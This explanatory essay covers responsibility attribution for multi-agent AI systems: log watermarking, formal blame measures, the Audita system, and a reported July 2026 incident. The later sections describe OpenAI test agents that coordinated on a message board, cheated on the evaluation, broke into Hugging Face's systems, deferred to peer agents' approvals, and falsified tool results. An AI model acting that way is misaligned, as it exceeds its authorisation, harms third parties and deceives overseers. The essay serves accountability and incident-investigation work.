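Text marks don't help with an agent that mainly calls tools. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that logs store such an agent's actions in a structured form and lose most of the tokens that would have carried the mark. Several groups have therefore put marks into the agent's choice of actions. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SeqWM, which uses a secret key and the agent's last three actions to select some of the available next actions. It then makes the agent slightly more likely to choose one of those. To test a log, the auditor counts how often the agent chose a favoured action and compares that count with the counts for 1,000 wrong keys. A missing action affects only the few choices around it, so the auditor can still use an incomplete log.

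Evidence builds slowly because a mark can exist only where the agent has a real choice. On short jobs with an average of 1.4 usable decisions, Gao and colleagues needed about ten runs to identify the agent reliably. On household tasks with more than 20 decisions, a single run was usually enough. An agent that held the checker role for two minutes might not make enough decisions to be identified. A company might also hesitate to let a secret key influence whether a checker approves or blocks a payment. The main mark in TRACE favours no action overall, but this means it carries no signal when the agent is certain what to do.

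Forgery is another risk. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, found that someone who studies enough old logs can learn an owner's mark and make that owner look responsible for a false log. Tying the mark to a new identifier for each session made this much harder.

These methods test whether a particular agent or owner produced a log, and Gao and colleagues leave the marking of interactions between agents to future work. The studies also don't test what happens when a role moves. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Is This Your Agent?*. They put the mark in the sentences an agent writes to explain each action, and recovered 98.5% of the identifying bits even though the agents' memories, skills or prompts changed between tasks. A mark like this would probably stay with B after a new prompt changed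 its role from checker to planner. An auditor could then recognise B in both roles, but would need another record to find out when it switched.

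## Audita: calculating responsibility from signed records

An investigator who knows which agent did what must still decide how much each action mattered, and experts often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues gave three experts 289 logs from teams of language-model agents and asked them to mark the steps that led to failure. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of how the job should have gone. One expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept a team that started by writing code.

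Yeonjun In and colleagues therefore keep every expert's answer and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. The ranking helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure how much each step contributed to a loss. Two branches of mathematics offer such a measure. Theories of causation give each agent a degree of responsibility, and game theory divides the loss among the agents.

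### Degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of whether an agent caused an outcome is to ask whether it would have happened without the agent's action. This test fails when more agents contribute than are needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), use a more generous test of *actual causation*, which means what caused one particular event. Roughly, a voter is a cause if the vote would have been decisive after some of the other votes had changed. If *k* is the smallest number of changes needed, the voter's degree of responsibility is

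1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anyone who isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

The degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, so they are not shares of a single responsibility. A voter's degree also depends on how much that voter controls. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), two voters support the winner, one with 8 votes and the other with 3. The first has a degree of 1. The second has a degree of 1/2, because the 3 votes would be decisive if the first voter had split the 8 votes evenly.

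The result also depends on which events the investigator includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. If the investigator's model includes only the throws, both children are causes and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. An investigator therefore needs to know which actions took effect, which a log of commands alone may not show.

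A degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern use *blame* for the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

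### Dividing a loss between two agents

The *Shapley value* starts from the total loss and divides it. Imagine correcting the agents' behaviour one agent at a time, in every possible order. An agent's blame is the average improvement when its turn comes. For two agents, let Δ<sub>1</sub> be what the team would gain if agent 1 alone did its best, Δ<sub>2</sub> the same for agent 2, and Δ<sub>12</sub> the gain if both did. Then

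blame of agent 1 = ½ Δ<sub>1</sub> + ½ (Δ<sub>12</sub> − Δ<sub>2</sub>)

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use a small game to show what can go wrong. Each agent chooses action 0, 1 or 2, and the team earns:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
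| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both choose 0, the team earns 0 instead of the 2 it could have earned. Either agent could have made up the full difference by choosing 2, so Δ<sub>1</sub>, Δ<sub>2</sub> and Δ<sub>12</sub> are all 2. Each agent's blame is ½ × 2 + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1.

Suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead. The team earns 0.9, so the loss shrinks to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, so Δ<sub>2</sub> is 0. Agent 1's blame therefore rises to ½ × 1.1 + ½ × (1.1 − 0) = 1.1, even though its new choice reduced the loss.

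Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can rule this out and also meet three other reasonable conditions: the blame adds up to the loss, agents that contribute equally get equal blame, and an agent that contributes nothing gets none. Any alternative has to give something up. Here are the results for the same game, with agent 1's blame before agent 2's:

| Method | Both choose 0 (loss 2) | Agent 1 chooses 1 (loss 1.1) |
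|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Each agent's own possible improvement | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Average participation, the researchers' new method | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 |

The second method lowers agent 1's blame when agent 1 does better, but in the first case it assigns 4 units of blame for a loss of 2. Average participation never assigns more total blame than the loss, but it can leave part of the loss unassigned, here about 0.37.

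This matters if agents respond to blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they may incur. With Shapley blame, such an agent could have a reason to avoid a partial improvement.

Degrees of responsibility and Shapley blame ignore duties, as does the logicians' counterfactual responsibility. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a driver who obeyed the law gets more blame for a crash than one who ran a stop sign, because only the law-abiding driver had a way to probably avoid the crash, which was to speed.

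### What Audita records

Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University add duties to the calculation in Audita, a system they describe in *AUDITA* and designed mainly for fleets of robots that take orders from language models. Every message between agents has five parts:

- its author
- its content, such as a command to speed up
- citations of the earlier messages it acts on
- the effect that its author commits to producing
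- the author's signature

Audita rejects commands without citations, and recipients acknowledge every delivery. It stores the messages in a hash-chained log, as PeerReview does. Ordinary agent logs lack the citations and promised effects. Software later sorts the messages into those that pass every check, those that fail any, and those that are missing but mentioned in another record.

Du and Chen treat an agent's citation of a message as an admission that it acted because of that message, so an investigator doesn't have to guess the connection. However, a language model may be wrong about what influenced it, or may lie. In *HANSARD*, a rival design by Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), an agent's explanation of its own actions never counts as evidence of cause. Recorders outside the agents' control instead note where each piece of an agent's input came from.

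Audita can catch some false citations by testing whether removing the cited message would have changed anything. Omitted citations are a bigger problem, because the uncited messages may never enter the calculation.

### From messages to a verdict

The operator first defines the bad outcome as a test on the recorded data, for example that a moving robot came within half a metre of a person. Audita then works in four steps:

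1. It checks whether each command's promised effect occurred and contributed to the outcome. If a halt stopped the robot before it could obey a dangerous command, Audita drops that command from the list of possible causes.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, if necessary holding some other events as they were. A set of |*X*| messages with |*W*| events held fixed gets the degree 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|). An agent receives the highest degree of any set that includes one of its messages.
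3. It replays the incident without the suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a preset margin.
4. It gives a verdict in the four parts of negligence law: which duties the agent had, whether it breached them, whether the agent's conduct was a cause of the outcome, and how serious the harm was.

An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the harm. An agent that broke a rule without contributing to the harm gets a finding of breach without causation, and one that contributed while following every rule gets a finding of causation without breach.

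Step 2 uses a newer definition of cause, in which an investigator may keep other events as they happened but may not change them. Sardianos and colleagues use the same definition and argue that 1/(*k* + 1) no longer applies, because *k* counts changes to other events and the definition doesn't allow any. Du and Chen avoid this problem by counting the members of the cause instead. In the 11–0 election, the smallest group that could have reversed the result has six voters, so each still gets a responsibility of 1/6.

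More fundamentally, any such number may not measure what people mean by responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

### Two commands, either one enough

In one of Du and Chen's incidents, two planners each tell a robot to speed up, and either command would have been enough to cause an accident. A dispatcher cites both commands in a single order, and the robot obeys. Suppose the company's list of duties, the *duty register*, sets a speed limit that both commands exceeded, and requires the dispatcher only to pass on orders accurately and the robot only to carry them out.

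Removing either planner's command leaves the other, so the accident still happens. Removing both prevents it. The smallest cause that includes a planner therefore has two members, and each planner's degree is 1/2. Removing the dispatcher's order alone would also have prevented the accident, as would removing the robot's action:

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | Keep to the speed limit | Yes | 1/2 |
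| Planner 2 | Keep to the speed limit | Yes | 1/2 |
| Dispatcher | Pass on orders accurately | No | 1 |
| Robot | Carry out orders | No | 1 |

The harm is the same in every row. In the simulation, Du and Chen measure it by the robot's kinetic energy when it came too close.

The two agents that only passed the commands along have the highest degrees, so an investigator who relied on the degrees alone would be misled. Audita marks these agents as *conduits* to distinguish them from the originators, and the duty findings clear them.

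If someone deleted planner 2's message from the record, Audita would report planner 1's degree of responsibility as a range from 1/2 to 1. The remaining evidence would prove a degree of at least 1/2, but it would no longer rule out that planner 1 was the only originator, in which case the degree would be 1.

Adding more planners would dilute their responsibility. With ten planners sending the same command, each would have a degree of 1/10. Sardianos and colleagues use the term *attribution laundering* for spreading a harmful act over redundant agents until none of them seems to matter. They propose to detect it by comparing the harm that removing all the agents would prevent, *v*(all), with the total for removing each one alone:

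(*v*(all) − sum of *v*(each)) / *v*(all)

For the two planners, the measure is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value and a clear warning. But if an investigator includes the dispatcher and the robot, it becomes (1 − 2) / 1 = −1, which suggests there was no laundering. The measure therefore depends on which agents the investigator includes. Audita's finding of culpability is harder to weaken by adding agents, because a planner that exceeded the limit is culpable with any degree above 0.

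### A halt that nobody sent

In another incident, a sensor detects a person entering the area where a robot is moving. The register requires a supervisor agent to send a halt within a set time. The supervisor sends nothing, and the robot comes too close to the person.

A log contains no entry for a message that nobody sent, so Audita uses the register to identify duties that required a message and adds each missing message to the list of possible causes. To test a missing halt, the software works out what halt the supervisor's approved rules would have produced from the recorded sensor data, adds it, and reruns the incident.

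The halt would have prevented the accident, so the supervisor's degree is 1. Removing the command that set the robot moving would also have prevented it, so the author of that command has a degree of 1 too. Only the supervisor breached a duty, and only the supervisor is culpable.

Audita can therefore assign blame to an agent that took no step, which Who&When and TraceElephant don't allow. In the original payment example, it could assign blame to agent C, but only if the register showed that C had the duty to check at that moment.

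### How Audita scored

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school maths problems. A planner set up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and compared the degrees that each method reported with the correct ones:

| Method | Error (lower is better) |
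|---|---|
| Language-model judge naming one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties only | 0.159 |

The comparison is tilted in Audita's favour. The correct degrees of responsibility already took the registered duties into account, and without its duty findings Audita did no better than removing one message at a time. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is an open model from 2024 and had to name a single culprit, so it couldn't score well when several agents shared responsibility. A fairer comparison would use a current model that could name several agents and give each a degree. When a much smaller model ran the team, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

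Du and Chen report that 95–98% of adverse incidents were joint failures of a solver and the aggregator, though they had expected few joint failures. Their counts are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41, so the lowest rate is actually 91%. Even at that rate, naming only one agent would have left out a cause in almost every incident.

This result also depends on the agents' duties. The aggregator was a joint cause because fulfilling one of its duties would have prevented nearly every failure. A team whose aggregator had no such duty might have far more failures with a single cause. The finding therefore shows how common shared causes can be when duties overlap, but the rate may differ in other teams.

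Other teams show a similar pattern. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labeled the culprit. They inferred each agent's duties from its role name, so some of the silent agents may have had no duty to speak up.

### A benchmark based on real accidents

For physical accidents, Du and Chen built a benchmark called CulpaBench, with more than 1,000 simulated incidents. They based its types of incident on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American workplace-safety agencies:

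| Main pattern | Records |
|---|---|
| One wrong command | 11 |
| A missing safeguard or absent supervisor | 11 |
| A robot starting unexpectedly during maintenance | 7 |
| An interrupted command or a defeated protection | 6 |
| Several failures that were all necessary | 6 |
| An error passed along a chain | 1 |

The missing safeguards and unexpected starts make up 18 of the 42 records, which is good evidence that a method must handle omissions. None of the records has two causes that were each sufficient on their own. Du and Chen took that type of incident from the literature on law and causation, so the two-planner example is a test of logic, not a common kind of accident.

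Audita found the correct degrees of responsibility in every type of incident, while the judges' average errors were between 0.303 and 0.343. But the same researchers built both the method and the benchmark, and both use the same definition of responsibility. The researchers wrote the code for the correct answers separately, and comparing the two programs exposed a bug in how Audita handles halts. The perfect score shows that the software follows its definition accurately, but not that a court or an accident investigator would accept that definition.

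The most useful test for anyone who relies on language-model judges used 300 accidents that no agent had caused. Audita blamed nobody, but the judges named an agent every time, even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to answer "none". Language models don't always name a culprit, since Arslan's auditor accused nobody in defect-free supply chains when no agent reported a problem. CulpaBench's judges were told that an accident had happened, which may have made them more likely to blame someone.

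The judges also erred when an omission caused the accident. In 74 accidents, a robot started during maintenance because nobody had sent the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the agent that should have sent the halt. An investigator who draws up a list of suspects from the log would leave that agent out.

### Change the duties and the culprit changes

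The most important result for teams that swap roles comes from an experiment in which Du and Chen changed only the registered duties. The agents' actions, the effects of those actions, and every degree of responsibility stayed the same, yet the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The exact rate depends on which sets of duties they compared, but it is high enough to show that a perfect record of events doesn't settle who was at fault. Du and Chen conclude that a verdict must always come with the duties it assumes.

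None of CulpaBench's types of incident moves a duty from one agent to another during a run, so what happens then is a matter of inference. Take the original payment example, and suppose A had a duty to pay the amount on the invoice. A is then a cause with a degree of 1, is in breach, and is culpable whatever the rule about handoffs. The finding about the checker depends on that rule:

| When does the role move? | Missing check that Audita would examine | Who would be in breach besides A? |
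|---|---|---|
| When the planner sends the messages | C's | C, which may not have known |
| When the new holder receives its message | B's | B, which the planner had told to stop |
| For each agent, when it receives its own message | None | Nobody, unless the planner had a duty to keep a checker in place |

The rule about handoffs affects even the causal part of the verdict, because Audita counts a missing message as a cause only if someone had a duty to send it. In the experiment, the degrees stayed the same while the duties changed. When a duty moves to another agent, the list of possible causes can also change.

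Audita might also miss the planner's part in the failure. It counts a command as a cause only if a chain of citations connects the command to the outcome. The planner's message stopped B from acting, and A had no reason to cite it when submitting the payment. Read literally, the method would drop that message and clear the planner of causing the loss. It would consider the planner only if the register required the planner to keep a checker in place, because failing to do so would then count as an omission.

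Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if that agent's recorded conduct met its duties. They tested this in 600 simulated incidents with a dishonest agent whose signatures were valid. In one attack, the dishonest agent waited for an innocent agent's normal message, cited that message, and then issued a harmful command that it would otherwise have withheld. The innocent agent became a genuine cause with a degree of 1 in every incident, but Audita never found it culpable. Audita also requires someone to control the register.

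That proof takes the register as given. An orchestrator that can reassign duties could give C the checker role moments before a loss, and C's silence might then count as a breach. Audita allows a duty to depend on which messages an agent had received, so the company can guard against this by wording the register so that C's duty to check payments begins only once C has acknowledged the role. If the planner also had to follow the safer handoff and keep B as checker until then, the planner would be in breach, but B and C would not.

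A company whose agents swap roles should therefore treat every change to the register as a separate signed message, with a receipt from each affected agent. If the rule for when a role moves is still disputed after an incident, an investigator can calculate the verdict under each plausible version and report which findings stay the same. In the payment example, A would be culpable under all three versions.

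### What Audita cannot certify

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can rerun the system exactly, using the same model, software and random seeds and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. A company that rents a model usually can't do this, so it would have to repeat the replay many times and accept a statistical result.

The second assumption is that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita could not trace 15.7% of the responsibility. It didn't overstate any agent's responsibility in 1,200 such tests, but it could clear an agent only on the recorded evidence.

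The third is that nobody steals a signing key. If someone used C's key to approve a payment, Audita would attribute the approval to C.

The calculation also becomes slow when many messages might have contributed. It took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidate messages and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 20 candidates would take more than an hour, and 30 would take nearly seven weeks. The method also needs an outcome that occurs at a definite moment, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually. Du and Chen have not yet tested it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. They intend the verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, which would still have to decide who is liable.

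Finally, Du and Chen prove that, for an auditor who has only the record, no standard of breach can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. The proof needs only one *honest error*, in which an agent follows all its duties and still gets a harmful wrong answer. The standard would have to clear that agent for following its duties and also catch it for its wrong answer.

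Suppose A misreads a blurred scan of a $4,200 invoice as $9,200, follows every step of its instructions, and pays $9,200. The record shows that the payment matches the amount A read. To find A at fault for the wrong amount, an auditor would need to know the invoice's actual amount, which is what the company had asked A to find out.

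## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: roles that agents gave each other

Audita judges agents against duties that somebody registered beforehand. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in roles that no person had designed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software and intended each agent to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They found a way to leave each other messages, worked together to cheat on the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of them also falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

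The fullest account of how the agents organised themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, mostly between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

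### A division of labour that nobody designed

The board began when an agent that was stuck on its task asked for help. About ten hours later, another agent introduced itself. It had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The first agent decided that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it a file of notes. The newcomer had already chosen a name similar to the first agent's, and in its reasoning it called the first agent its predecessor.

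This successor decided to delegate most of the work and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that its share fell from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. The agents that received its assignments often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the successor. Both figures are rough, because with a sample of 30 the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and METR calculated the 10% by comparing two ways of classifying messages.

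Several kinds of role appeared within days:

| Role | What its holder did | How an agent got it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Divided up projects and assigned the parts | From a predecessor, or by starting to give assignments |
| Owner | Ran a project, or controlled a shared tool or file | Often from a coordinator |
| Recruiter | Found agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments | From a coordinator |
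| Test subject | Ran an experiment that could ruin its own task | By volunteering, sometimes under pressure |
| Specialist | Worked on one part of the attack | From a coordinator, or by joining in |

The agents also developed conventions for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, GO to let them proceed, or VETO to block a plan. In one case, an agent that owned a shared file stopped replying, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it for taking over.

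This handoff left better evidence than a takeover in ALLIANCE, where robots don't announce why they are taking a task. The countdown gave the time and the reason, and the owner's reply showed that it accepted the change. Other handoffs were much worse. In one, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took silence as consent.

Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. As with the planner's message in the payment example, a signature did not prove that the sender had the right to give orders. METR also found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

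### Assignments without authority

In the payment example, a record of delegation can lead from the checker to the planner and then to the finance manager, whereas on the message board a chain of assignments led back to an agent that had appointed itself. OpenAI had instructed each agent to exploit its own target program through one specified weakness, so no agent had any authority over Hugging Face's systems to pass on.

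Agents sometimes treated each other's messages as authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed, reasoning "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" This resembles the danger Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which agents carry out instructions without questioning them. Other agents refused to take part after seeing what the agents on the board were doing.

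Orders explain only part of the attack. METR used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In that sample, 97 hoped to learn how the test was scored, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't check the classifications closely. Still, most of these agents seem to have taken on the work without being assigned it, as ALLIANCE robots do.

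The agent that sends the most assignments may not matter most to a particular outcome. The successor ran much of the cheating research but was not a main coordinator of the attack. METR believes that the first agent started the search that led to Hugging Face and that other agents later directed the break-in. METR could identify which agent probably assigned one crucial early step only because the agent that did the work reasoned that it must report to a particular colleague.

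Roles like these create duties only among the agents themselves. An owner that lost a shared file failed its teammates, but its duty to OpenAI was to keep to its own task. A duty register like Audita's would have listed only OpenAI's original instructions, and every attacker would have breached them, whatever its role on the board. The roles still help establish cause, because they show which agents got others to act.

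### How investigators rebuilt the events

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Each transcript recorded one agent's run, including its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The board showed what agents had told each other, but the investigators often couldn't understand a message without knowing what its author was doing, so they matched messages to the points in the transcripts where agents wrote and read them.

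At first, the investigators weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. They also thought the first word of the successor's name referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. With a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author, and names usually did belong to one agent.

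The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spacing the steps in between evenly. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from the ones on either side. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy over long stretches without any.

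That is accurate enough to show how a project grew from hour to hour, but not to settle a dispute over sixteen seconds without a checker. It also leaves some doubt about which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a record before the agent whose method spread, but METR acknowledges that its timestamps may be wrong. Matched messages help because they show the order of events without relying on clocks.

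To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for who wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a probable author for six more, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity that week. "Well over" is slightly too confident, because one miss in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%.

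The same check had earlier exposed a serious gap in the first set of about 285 transcripts, which came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. When METR took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample, it could trace only three to agents in that set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. They learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully falsified some entries. An investigator who receives a selection of logs should therefore test its coverage before drawing conclusions from it.

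### What is missing or false

Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some end early, and others have gaps where an agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state. METR estimates that it has a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The resets also erased the agents' memories. One agent found its own messages on the board but did not remember sending them, so questioning it, the method Cranefield and Oren suggest, would not have filled the gap. METR also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

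The copy of the board may not be complete either. Agents also communicated in other places, though METR thinks they sent only a small minority of the relevant messages there. By the time OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, agents had enough control of its systems that they could probably have deleted messages. METR saw only failed attempts to do so and thinks successful ones are unlikely, but it can't rule them out. A tamper-evident log, with copies of its hashes stored elsewhere, could have shown whether any messages had been deleted.

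At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that an agent had falsified. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and METR found little sign that they meant to deceive people. All the falsified results METR noticed were small, obvious experiments. But more skilful falsification would be harder to notice, and METR's search missed at least one falsified record that METR knew about.

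OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record, but METR guesses that a scoring model would have read transcripts like the ones it received.

The third weakness is in the analysis, for which the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol because the transcripts were so long. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that people took some time to catch. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

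The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One attacker had submitted a malicious change, described in harmless terms, to a private Hugging Face project. The first analysing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, thought the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had the board's approval and might have believed it had the owner's. The investigators' own analysis had therefore treated approval from agents with no authority as an excuse. The auditor in Arslan's supply chain made a similar mistake when it repeated the agents' accusations.

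The analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because the model that did it, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The message counts and traced samples are therefore stronger evidence than the descriptions of what particular agents intended, many of which the investigators couldn't fully check.

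### Who answers for it

Seven hundred attackers would normally pose a severe problem of many hands. But OpenAI ran all of them, so nobody has to divide the blame among the agents to find a company that must answer. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is a fair answer to the question of who assigned the work. It doesn't settle who is answerable, because people at OpenAI had chosen to run the tests and had received warnings, which the technical report lists:

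| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents gaining forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the board meant |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal service, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
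| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The company therefore had much of the relevant knowledge before the attack, but it was spread across different people. The owners of the *Herald* had also been warned, four years before the disaster. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It also found that its system for monitoring chains of thought, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its remedies include rules that assign duties to people, which the agents' logs could not do. These rules make it clearer when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

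MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. It rests on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance (broadly, endangering or interfering with the public).

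The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", rather than a case of agents going rogue, on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On that theory, California has to show what the company knew and did, not which agent coordinated the others. The two sides already disagree about what the company knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that Hugging Face's answers the next day helped confirm the connection.

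Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may be relevant to whether the danger was widely known, but a danger every lab knows about is also easier to foresee. The court has not yet tested the state's allegations.

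### How independent was the investigation?

The METR report is of limited use for deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen, because its scope excluded most of that question. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's handling of the incident.

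The published accounts differ even on which dates the investigation was meant to cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the same dates. METR's full report treats the earlier days as in scope but devotes little space to them.

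OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Otherwise, the commenter argued, lawmakers should consider requiring such investigations after serious incidents.

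METR's report answers part of this criticism. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also praises the company for inviting the investigators back twice and sharing more data. METR admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

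The candid admission supports the critic's main point. An investigator who needs a company's goodwill to get more logs has a reason to be gentle, even if unpaid. The jump from about 30% of the activity to over 90% shows how much depended on OpenAI's decision to share more.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR made this proposal in late July, shortly before its agreement with OpenAI. The proposal covers three topics that the agreement left out: whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

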